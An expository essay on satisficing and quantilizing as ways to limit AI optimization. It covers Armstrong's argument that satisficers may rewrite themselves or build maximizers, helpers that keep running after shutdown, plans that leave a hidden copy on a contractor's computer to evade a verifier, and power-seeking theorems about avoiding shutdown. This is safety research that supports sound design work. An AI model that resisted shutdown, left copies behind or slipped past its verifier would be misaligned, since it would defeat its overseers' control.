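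Culture also seems to matter. Roets, Schwartz and Guan (2012), in *The Tyranny Of Choice*, compared several societies and concluded that maximizing lowers well-being much less where people don't see individual choice as the route to happiness. The studies give people some reason to settle for good enough, but they provide little evidence about whether satisficing is really optimizing, because questionnaires do not record how people stop searching.

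### Robust satisficing

In his lecture, Simon says that planners facing a problem too complex to solve exactly can find either the best solution for a simplified version of the world or an adequate solution for a more realistic one. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a version of the second approach, robust satisficing, in what he calls info-gap decision theory. Planners first set the result they need, then choose the plan that can tolerate the largest error in their estimates and still deliver that result.

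Suppose plan A is forecast to save $20 million and plan B $14 million. For every 10% by which the forecasts are wrong, A loses $2 million of its savings and B loses $0.5 million. The planners choose the plan that can tolerate the larger error and still save what they need. If they need $10 million, A can tolerate an error of 50% and B one of 80%, so they choose B. If they need $13 million, A can tolerate 35% and B only 20%, so they choose A. Raising the requirement above $12 million therefore moves them from B to A, even though A's savings fall faster as the error grows.

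Critics have objected that this method is worst-case optimization under another name. In a sense they are right, because the planners maximize the error they can tolerate, though they are at least maximizing a margin of safety instead of the score. But the margin covers only errors the planners have thought to model. If an option damages something that no forecast includes, the planners get no warning.

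### Thresholds when search gets cheap

How a selection rule's threshold is set matters more than whether the rule is called optimizing. A random-order satisficer with a fixed threshold limits amplification to 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of verified plans that meet the threshold. But if the threshold comes from the search formula, *q* shrinks as search takes fewer resources. With uniform offers, *q* = √(2*c*), where *c* is the resources used to examine each offer, so a hundredfold fall in *c* raises the amplification factor tenfold.

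In the worst case, hidden damage has the same effect as a higher search cost per plan. A satisficer examines 1/*q* plans on average, so its expected search cost is *c*/*q*. If the average hidden damage per verified plan is *k*, the worst-case expected damage is *k*/*q*, and the total is (*c* + *k*)/*q*. The best guaranteed result therefore comes from setting *R* so that *c* + *k* equals the expected gain over *R* from one more draw.

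This example uses the same 5,000 verified plans, with scores that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation worth $1 million. If each of the five harmful plans does $10 million of hidden damage, k is $10,000. The table shows the best threshold, in standard deviations above the mean, with and without that fee. The last row uses the median price per proof from Serbanuta and colleagues' study.

| Cost of examining a plan | Threshold for search cost alone | Worst-case harm | Threshold with hidden damage included | Worst-case harm |
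|---|---|---|---|---|
| $47,000 | 1.28 | 1% | 1.19 | 0.9% |
| $3,400 | 2.33 | 10% | 1.83 | 2.9% |
| $280 | 3.09 | 100% | 1.93 | 3.7% |
| $1.20 | 4.4 | 100% | 1.94 | 3.8% |

If searching costs $1.20 a plan, the threshold based on that cost alone admits about one plan in 170,000. A satisficer with only 5,000 plans would then usually examine them all and take the best, as a maximizer would. When hidden damage is included, the threshold never rises above 1.94, which is also the cut-off of the best quantilizer in the earlier example.

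The system can't work out k from the scores, so designers shouldn't let it recalculate its own threshold from the resources it sees proofs using. If they did, it would raise the threshold whenever proofs took fewer resources.

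## Why a satisficer may build or become a maximizer

Fixing the threshold in advance protects people only as long as the system keeps using it. A satisficer can choose any plan whose expected score meets the threshold, and handing the task to a maximizer has a very good expected score. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code or write new programs may therefore become a maximizer or build one.

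### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent whose score U is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument compares the expected score when this agent maximizes U with the expected score when it satisfices:

E[U | the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | the agent satisfices U]

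Both versions face the same decisions. The maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so the maximizer does at least as well. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches nine, a maximizer in its place would reach nine too, by following the same strategy or a better one. That strategy may be long and complicated, whereas changing the decision rule may take a few lines of code, so an agent looking for any adequate plan may find the rewrite easier. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless very well-written criteria prevent this.

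Armstrong notes that the inequality can fail if other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer. For example, people might switch off a maximizer but tolerate a satisficer, if they can tell the two apart. The inequality also leaves out the time and computing power that maximizing uses.

A reader called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer has to change its rule to reach its threshold. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

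Armstrong added the example to the post and concluded that an agent that picks a whole strategy before the show would decide at the start to refuse the nine, and so would act like a maximizer here without any rewriting. Another commenter pointed out that such an agent still differs from a maximizer whenever several strategies reach the threshold. With a target of 8.5, for instance, Sally could accept the nine.

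The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sally could get the same result by raising her threshold to ten for the evening, without becoming a maximizer. Her problem is that she applies one threshold to each move separately, while her target is for the whole show. Quantilizing the maintenance schedule one day at a time went wrong earlier for a similar reason.

### A helper that keeps running

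A satisficer can also build a maximizer without changing its own code. Suppose it has to save $10 million on a power grid, and one acceptable plan is to install a scheduling program instructed to make costs as low as possible. Once the program has saved $10 million, the satisficer has met its goal, but the program keeps cutting costs.

Tyler (2009) raised this problem in *Stopping Superintelligence* while asking how to build a powerful agent that doesn't resist being switched off. Such an agent may build other machines or subcontract its work, and people who turn it off may then face "an army of its minions and hired help" still carrying out the original task. It may even have a reason to spread its work in advance to defend against attacks on its center of operations.

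Tyler suggests counting any machine the agent builds as part of its body, so that switching off the agent means switching off the machine too. Tyler also suggests keeping track of subcontractors so that the agent can tell them to stop. Before the switch-off, the agent should spend a period in which its score depends on not doing its former work, which gives it a reason to call off its helpers. Tyler thinks these steps would be fairly effective.

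However, Tyler also describes a dilemma about the agent's time horizon. If the agent cares about what happens after the switch-off date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to look after its interests. If it doesn't care, it can leave problems for after that date, for instance by storing waste in a way that becomes dangerous later.

### Acceptable plans and chosen plans

Armstrong's inequality shows that a satisficer would accept a maximizer as its replacement, but not that it would choose one. A satisficer accepts many plans, including some strange ones. Arbital's *Other-izing*, a page on the search for a better decision rule, considers an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If it has a policy worth 0.98, it could equally well approve a lottery that uses this policy 97% of the time and a worthless one the other 3%.

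Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines a decision rule as reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of a successor that also uses it, and as reflectively stable if the agent would approve only of such successors. Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer would approve of either a satisficer or a maximizer as its successor.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why a satisficer with a high enough expected score wouldn't remain one. Armstrong replied that if staying a satisficer were always enough to meet the threshold, the agent would never get anything done. In cases that matter, it has to act, and becoming a maximizer is one action that meets the threshold.

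How likely the agent is to take that action depends on how it searches. Suppose plans come in random order from the base distribution γ. Let d be the probability that a draw hands the job to a maximizer and reaches the threshold that way, and g the probability that a draw reaches it in some other way. The satisficer then hands over the job with probability

d / (d + g)

If d is one in a million and g is one in ten, this happens about one time in 100,000. If the task is so hard that g is also one in a million, it happens half the time. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore most worrying for difficult tasks. It is also more worrying when the agent examines short plans first, because an instruction to maximize is short.

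### Capping the expectation or capping the score

Some of the disagreement about Armstrong's argument comes from two ways of formalizing the idea that nine paperclips are enough. Armstrong's satisficer caps the expected number, so in effect it cares about min(E[paperclips], 9). A commenter found it more natural to cap the number of paperclips before taking the expectation, which gives E[min(paperclips, 9)]. The table compares the two formulas for four plans, each of which makes no paperclips if it fails.

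| Plan | min(E[paperclips], 9) | E[min(paperclips, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Ten with probability 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| A trillion with probability 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 9 | about 10⁻⁹⁹ |

Armstrong's satisficer is equally content with all four plans, including the last, which is almost certain to produce nothing. An agent with a capped score chooses the plan that is certain to produce nine paperclips. It would not want to be replaced by an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would gamble on producing a trillion and lower the agent's expected capped score from 9 to 8.1.

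But an agent that maximizes its expected capped score is already a maximizer, with the fault described earlier of going to great lengths to make success slightly more certain.

Designers could tell the capped-score agent to stop at an expected score of 8.9, but Armstrong's argument would then apply again, because a maximizer of the capped score would also reach 8.9. Armstrong ended one exchange in the comments by saying that satisficers in one sense of the word tend to become maximizers, while those in the other sense are maximizers already.

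Setting several thresholds helps somewhat. An agent that has to save $10 million and also keep the power on 99.9% of the time would reject a program that maximizes savings and lets the power fail. When a commenter suggested something similar, Armstrong replied that several requirements can be merged into the single requirement that the expected value of the smallest margin be above zero. A maximizer of that margin would then qualify. The commenter answered that this maximizer would at least have to attend to everything on the list, and that a longer list would make it harder to neglect something people care about. That seems right, but it doesn't help with hidden harm.

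### Aiming for a range

A satisficer accepts an unlimited maximizer because the satisficer sets a minimum score but no maximum. One commenter on the 2011 post suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot that range, so an agent with this utility has a reason not to build one. Armstrong later described agents of this kind, which want their expected score to lie inside an interval.

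An agent that only needs its expected number of paperclips to fall within an interval containing ten could still build a maximizer of something else. A machine that brings the final count as close to ten as possible would meet this goal, but might use enormous resources to check the count. The agent could also build a paperclip maximizer with a small probability. If the maximizer would make a million paperclips, building it with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise doing nothing gives an expected ten.

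The interval does limit the odds of such a lottery, while an ordinary satisficer's rule does not limit them. If the number of paperclips is never negative and its expected value is at most 11, the probability of ending up with a million or more is at most 11 in a million. So the more paperclips a runaway helper would make, the less likely the agent can be to build it.

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several co-authors have turned the idea into an algorithm for tasks with many steps. In the version by Dima and colleagues, the agent first works out which expected totals it could reach from each situation. It then chooses actions that keep its target reachable and passes a new target to the next step.

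Suppose a factory agent aims to make 10 parts in expectation and considers ordering material from a supplier that delivers half the time. The agent can make 0 to 20 parts if the material arrives and 0 to 12 if it doesn't, so ordering allows expected totals from 0 to 16. The target of 10 lies 62.5% of the way up that range. The agent keeps the same relative position afterwards, so it aims for 12.5 parts if the material arrives and 7.5 if it doesn't, which average to 10.

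If an action cannot reach the target, the agent mixes it with one that overshoots it. For example, if one action yields at most 8 parts and another yields 14, the agent can choose the second a third of the time, for an average of up to 10 parts.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total ends up in the target range if the task was feasible at the start and the world model is correct. The world must have finitely many states, none of which can recur. Computation per task grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions, so the agent doesn't have to search through whole policies as a sequence quantilizer does. Even when the target range has no effective upper end and the agent therefore starts out as a satisficer, the ranges for later steps shrink and may stop short of the maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

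The same method works for probabilities. For example, designers could require at least a 95% chance that a repair succeeds and at most a 1% chance that a line overheats. Dima and colleagues suggest that such targets could be useful for provably safe AI.

The guarantee covers the expected totals but not how the agent reaches them. If one of the agent's actions starts another optimizer, the algorithm treats that action like any other with a predicted result. Heitzig's group has acknowledged that a ban on maximizing should probably also cover causing others to maximize, but left this outside the project's scope.

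Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham again gives the agent an objective to increase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a measure of people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, with deductions for inequality and risk. The agent maximizes this measure "softly", favoring better actions without always taking the best one. The paper cautiously suggests that this may be safer than maximizing utility directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves that the measure must take particular mathematical forms to have certain desirable properties. An agent with this objective would have a reason not to build a helper that disempowers people, as long as the measure reflects the loss.

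### Quantilizers and their successors

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because delegating to a maximizer may be very rare under γ. If people would delegate a decision to an unlimited maximizer once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times, however well the maximizer would score.

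*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. This can be true even though γ limits how often a quantilizer builds a successor of a given kind, because that limit doesn't make it prefer successors that quantilize.

This matters if the people whom γ imitates often delegate work to software. If 20% of the plans from γ delegate work to a program, and one in 100 of those programs simply maximizes the score, then 0.2% of the plans include a maximizer. If those plans also score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one 2% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer 20% of the time. Programs that quantilize would usually score lower than programs that maximize, so selecting for high scores favors maximizers over successors that quantilize.

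The objection is a case of a more general objection to randomizing. Under an ordinary utility function, a lottery among options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal, so an agent that sometimes takes worse options has a reason to remove the lottery from its code. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes an agent to which this argument doesn't apply. The agent believes its score may be wrong, knows only that the average size of the error under γ is at most some small number, and judges each policy by its worst case within that bound.

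Suppose an agent has 100 equally likely options, of which one scores 1.5, nine score 1 and the other 90 score 0. If the average error is at most 0.01, the errors add up to at most 1. All of that error may be in the top option, so an agent that always takes it may get a true score of only 0.5. An agent that draws at random from the top ten has an average score of 1.05, of which at most 0.1 is error, so its true average is at least 0.95. Becoming a maximizer would lower its guaranteed average from 0.95 to 0.5, so it has a good reason to keep choosing at random from the top ten.

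The post also proves a version of this for agents that learn as they go. After each observation, the agent can update its objective so that, judged from the start, no other objective would do better. To do this, the agent must consider what it would have done if events had gone differently. The result depends on what the agent believes about its errors. If it thought that every option's error was small, not just the average error under γ, the worst case would give it no reason to randomize, and it would go back to maximizing.

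A reader of the post replied that most of the difficulty is in the assumption about the average error. If the assumption is true, a plan that builds a harmful optimizer must already be rare under γ, and a quantilizer that chooses its whole policy at the start is safe enough. But simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from other policies, so the ones that create optimizers may make up most of the top fraction. The mathematics gives an agent a reason to keep quantilizing, but people still have to choose a γ that makes the assumption true.

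### What a verifier could add

In the design for verified plans, the selection rule can be a fixed program that doesn't rewrite itself. The remaining danger is that a verified plan alters this program or starts another optimizer. The designers can require a proof that no plan writes to the computers that run the verifier and the selection rule. If they could also forbid plans that create new optimizers, the probability of delegating to a maximizer would be zero under every selection rule, whatever γ was.

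A ban on building new optimizers requires a definition of "new optimizer". *Mild optimization*, a wiki page on limiting how hard an AI system optimizes, points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular temperature. A ban that covers thermostats would also cover route planners and most industrial control systems. Banning only fully independent AI agents would miss many optimizers. Inside a program, taking the highest-ranking solution is about as easy as taking a random high-ranking one, so a maximizing step can take very little code. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that writing down such a ban is about as hard as writing down a safe goal, and Armstrong called it "very tricky".

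Rice's theorem also implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's outputs are always the best available. A verifier can get around this by rejecting every plan that it cannot prove will not create a maximizer, for instance by accepting only plans that install no software beyond an approved list of simple programs. *Mild optimization* likewise suggests that a satisficer can be relied on to stay mild only if it uses fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

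A rule against plans that involve new software would reject many useful plans. If only a tenth of the plans that used to pass involve no new software, the general limit on the risk from all other hidden harms becomes ten times as high.

The designers could instead limit things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power, money and network access of every process a plan starts, and require a proof that each process ends by a fixed date. These limits would stop the scheduling program in the earlier example from running indefinitely. They would not stop a plan that hires a company whose staff then build the optimizer, because a world model of a power grid probably doesn't include the company's staff.

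The verifier could also allow new optimizers that are provably as mild as the system that builds them, which *Mild optimization* suggests might be acceptable. It would require a proof that each successor quantilizes over an approved base distribution. But amplification factors multiply from one generation to the next, as they do over repeated decisions, so six generations of 0.1-quantilizers could reach a combined factor of a million. The proof would therefore have to count each successor's selection toward the same total limit on amplification as its builder's.

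## Theorems on power-seeking by agents that do not maximize

Even a satisficer that never rewrites its own code or builds a maximizer may tend to avoid shutdown, because staying on keeps many outcomes possible and shutting down leaves only one. Researchers call this ability to reach many outcomes "power". In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep power. A year later, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the result does not depend on maximizing.

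### Retargetable rules

A decision rule usually has a setting θ, such as a utility function that gives each outcome a score. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in B. A reshuffling φ gives the same scores to different outcomes, and φ·θ is the new setting. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling φ has this property for every θ:

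if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

A rule is retargetable if one fixed swap of scores makes it favor B whenever it had favored A. A rule that picks A at every setting is not retargetable.

The theorem uses a stronger version with *n* reshufflings. Each must turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and no two may ever produce the same setting. Each setting that favors A then leads to *n* settings that favor B, none of which is counted twice, so among all the reshufflings of any θ, at least *n* times as many favor B as favor A. Ties count for neither side, so the rule is at least as likely to pick B as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the reshufflings.

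If the rule depends only on scores, *n* is the number of separate copies of A that fit inside B. If A is one shutdown outcome and B is 99 outcomes that require staying on, *n* is 99, so at least 99% of the reshufflings of any utility function make staying on at least as likely as shutting down.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to either of two others. One of the three outcomes scores 10 and the others score 0, so there are three ways to assign the scores. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 accepts only the outcome that scores 10. It shuts down if shutting down leads to that outcome and stays on in the other two cases.

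Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from Pac-Man, where a ghost kills the player on one path and the other path leads to a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, and these scores can be reshuffled in six ways. The table shows how likely the player is to survive under various rules, with death standing for shutdown. Each column covers two of the six reshufflings.

| Rule | Shutdown scores 10 | Shutdown scores 5 | Shutdown scores 0 |
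|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, uniform γ, *q* = 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Best of two random outcomes | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Minimizer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Boltzmann choice, also called softmax, picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). The minimizer always takes the lowest score.

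All the rules except the satisficer with a threshold of 3 favor staying on in four of the six reshufflings. That satisficer favors staying on in only two and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say that it, too, is strictly more likely to stay on in two thirds of the cases, but their figures contradict this. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties.

Averaged over the six reshufflings, an agent using any rule in the table stays on exactly two thirds of the time. The same is true for any rule that always picks something and depends only on scores, because each outcome gets each score equally often across the reshufflings. Replacing a maximizer with a satisficer therefore doesn't lower this average.

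The paper proves its result for every kind of rule in the table. It also proves a general version for any rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected scores, such as one that always takes the option whose expected score is closest to a target. The options can be lotteries over outcomes, but the reshufflings must leave the set of available options unchanged.

### What the definition of a satisficer assumes

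Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks with equal probability among all options whose expected score reaches the threshold. If none does, every option gets probability zero, which counts as a tie. Their definition leaves out the search order in Simon's version.

The order in which a satisficer considers its options can reverse the result. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 3 always considers shutting down first. In the example with scores of 10, 5 and 0, it shuts down whenever shutdown scores 10 or 5, which happens in four of the six reshufflings. The theorem doesn't cover this satisficer, because its choice depends on the order as well as the scores. Designers could use this by having the search start with plans that end in shutdown, provided those plans can also do the job.

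The tendency to keep power concerns choices among final outcomes, not single moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing an outcome at random to driving to a random destination, and choosing each move at random to turning the steering wheel at random. Most destinations require staying on the road, but random steering soon takes the car off it. A system that chooses among complete verified plans is more like the driver with a destination, so the theorem is relevant to it.

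### Applying the theorem to verified plans

The theorem concerns only the options that the rule can choose from, and verification changes that set. Suppose a generator submits 1,000 plans, each with its own outcome. Ten end with the system switched off and 990 leave it running, so *n* is 99 in favor of staying on.

The designers now add a requirement that the system be off when the task is done. The verifier rejects 989 of the 990 plans that leave it running. The remaining one leaves a copy of the system on a contractor's computer, and it passes because the world model omits that computer. The verified safe set now has ten plans that end in a real shutdown and one that doesn't. So in at least ten of every eleven reshufflings, a rule that depends only on scores is at least as likely to pick a plan that ends in a real shutdown as the plan that leaves a copy.

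This gives only limited reassurance, because the designers use one particular score, not a random reshuffling. The surviving copy may go on saving money after the task ends, which could give that plan the highest score. A maximizer would then pick it every time, while random selection would pick it one time in 11 regardless of the scores.

Removing options can also break the symmetry that the theorem requires. Suppose that one plan leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Swapping X and shutdown gives a plan that leads to shutdown or Y with equal probability, and the theorem requires this plan to be available too. If the verifier has rejected it, the theorem may no longer apply. The tendency could still exist in that case, but this argument would not establish it.

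### Why a non-uniform base distribution can escape

The result for quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution γ, because swapping the scores of two plans then swaps their probabilities of being selected. If γ is not uniform, as when it imitates trusted people, each plan keeps its base probability when the scores are swapped, so the swap may not change which plan the rule favors.

Suppose that γ gives shutdown a probability of 98% and each of the other two outcomes 1%. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, a 0.5-quantilizer always shuts down if shutdown has the top score, 98% of the time if it comes second and 96% of the time if it comes last. It therefore favors shutdown in all six reshufflings of the scores.

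The quantilizer's usual cap provides the protection. The two outcomes that require staying on have a total base probability of 2%, so the system stays on at most 2%/*q* of the time. At *q* = 0.01 the cap exceeds 100% and has no effect, and the quantilizer stays on in four of the six reshufflings, as a maximizer does. A satisficer that draws its candidates from γ is a quantilizer, so the same applies to it. The cap helps only if γ favors giving up power. If γ is modeled on people who rarely switch their systems off, it adds to the tendency to stay on.

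### From decision rules to trained agents

Developers usually train an agent with rewards instead of writing its utility function, so it matters whether changing the rewards changes the outcomes the trained agent brings about. Turner and Tadepalli examine this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. DQN, an older learning method, explored too little to leave the first room, so no reward for collecting items could make it leave.

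A training method that can reach three more rooms is easier to redirect. The first room has only a key, and a sword is in a later room. If the key earns a larger reward than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. So at least as many of these reward settings lead the agent to leave as to stay.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect towards a wide range of outcomes, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power in the real world. They say their results do not prove that people will build such agents. The results are no cause for concern if the AI system shares human interests, and they don't apply if its decision rule is not retargetable. They find the tendency less worrying if reshuffling the rewards changes only the system's immediate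 actions and not the final outcomes.

They add in a footnote that rewards shape a trained agent but don't ensure that it pursues reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites Turner's argument on this point as a reason for caution. It leaves open, as an empirical question, whether leading trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Thorstad's objections

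The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the theorems prove much less than warnings about AI catastrophe require. Those warnings depend on many agents pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems establish only that agents tend to keep options open or avoid shutdown. Money is useful for many goals too, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about others and the law.

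Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning. This objection applies more to the 2021 theorem, his main example, than to its successor, which covers many kinds of decision rule and does not require a reinforcement learner. But Turner and Tadepalli rely on speculation to extend the successor's result to trained agents, and Thorstad replies that this step needs a separate, detailed argument.

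Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) makes two objections to the counting itself. In one, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. In the three-outcome example, eight such states would outnumber the two outcomes that require staying on by four to one. By the theorem's reasoning, at least 80% of reshufflings would then make entering Dreamland at least as likely as staying out.

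If that prediction is right, designers have an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the harmless states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, including behavior around shutdown. Uniform sampling, discussed earlier, had the same weakness because the odds depended on how someone wrote the plans down. The outcomes of staying on plausibly differ in ways that matter to many goals, while different dreams do not, but that is a claim about which goals agents have, and counting states can't support it.

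The other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad's example is a person who slightly values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but this person could not easily have ended up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of reshufflings that favor crime without making the person much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if training reliably gives an agent decent values, the number of terrible values it could have had matters little.

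This objection applies equally to the 2022 theorem. The share of reshufflings that favor keeping power is not the probability that a trained agent will seek power. Designers who choose among verified plans know how the plans are scored, which is more useful than the count. They can check whether plans that leave the system with more money, access or running time tend to score higher, although the check will miss any power that the world model leaves out.

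### A partial reply

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers skeptics including Thorstad with a more general argument that does not rely on reinforcement learning. Tarsney considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random without favoring any outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and others too, the agent is more likely to choose the situation with more options. It will almost certainly choose that situation if the extra options extend the range in every direction, as more money might.

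Real choices rarely compare so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, and the rest are equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first situation. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it has a 25% chance of getting that outcome there and only an 11% chance in the first. We can't tell which situation an agent picked at random would choose without knowing more about how its goals came about.

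Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict little about agents in a world where many others can keep them in check and seeking power has serious drawbacks. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome they wanted. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random, so Thorstad's objection about reshuffled values still stands.

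The proofs also assume a maximizer, which will accept some loss or risk to gain more options. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold has no such reason to accept a loss or risk for more power. It may still pick a plan that gains power, but only because that plan is one of many that are good enough.
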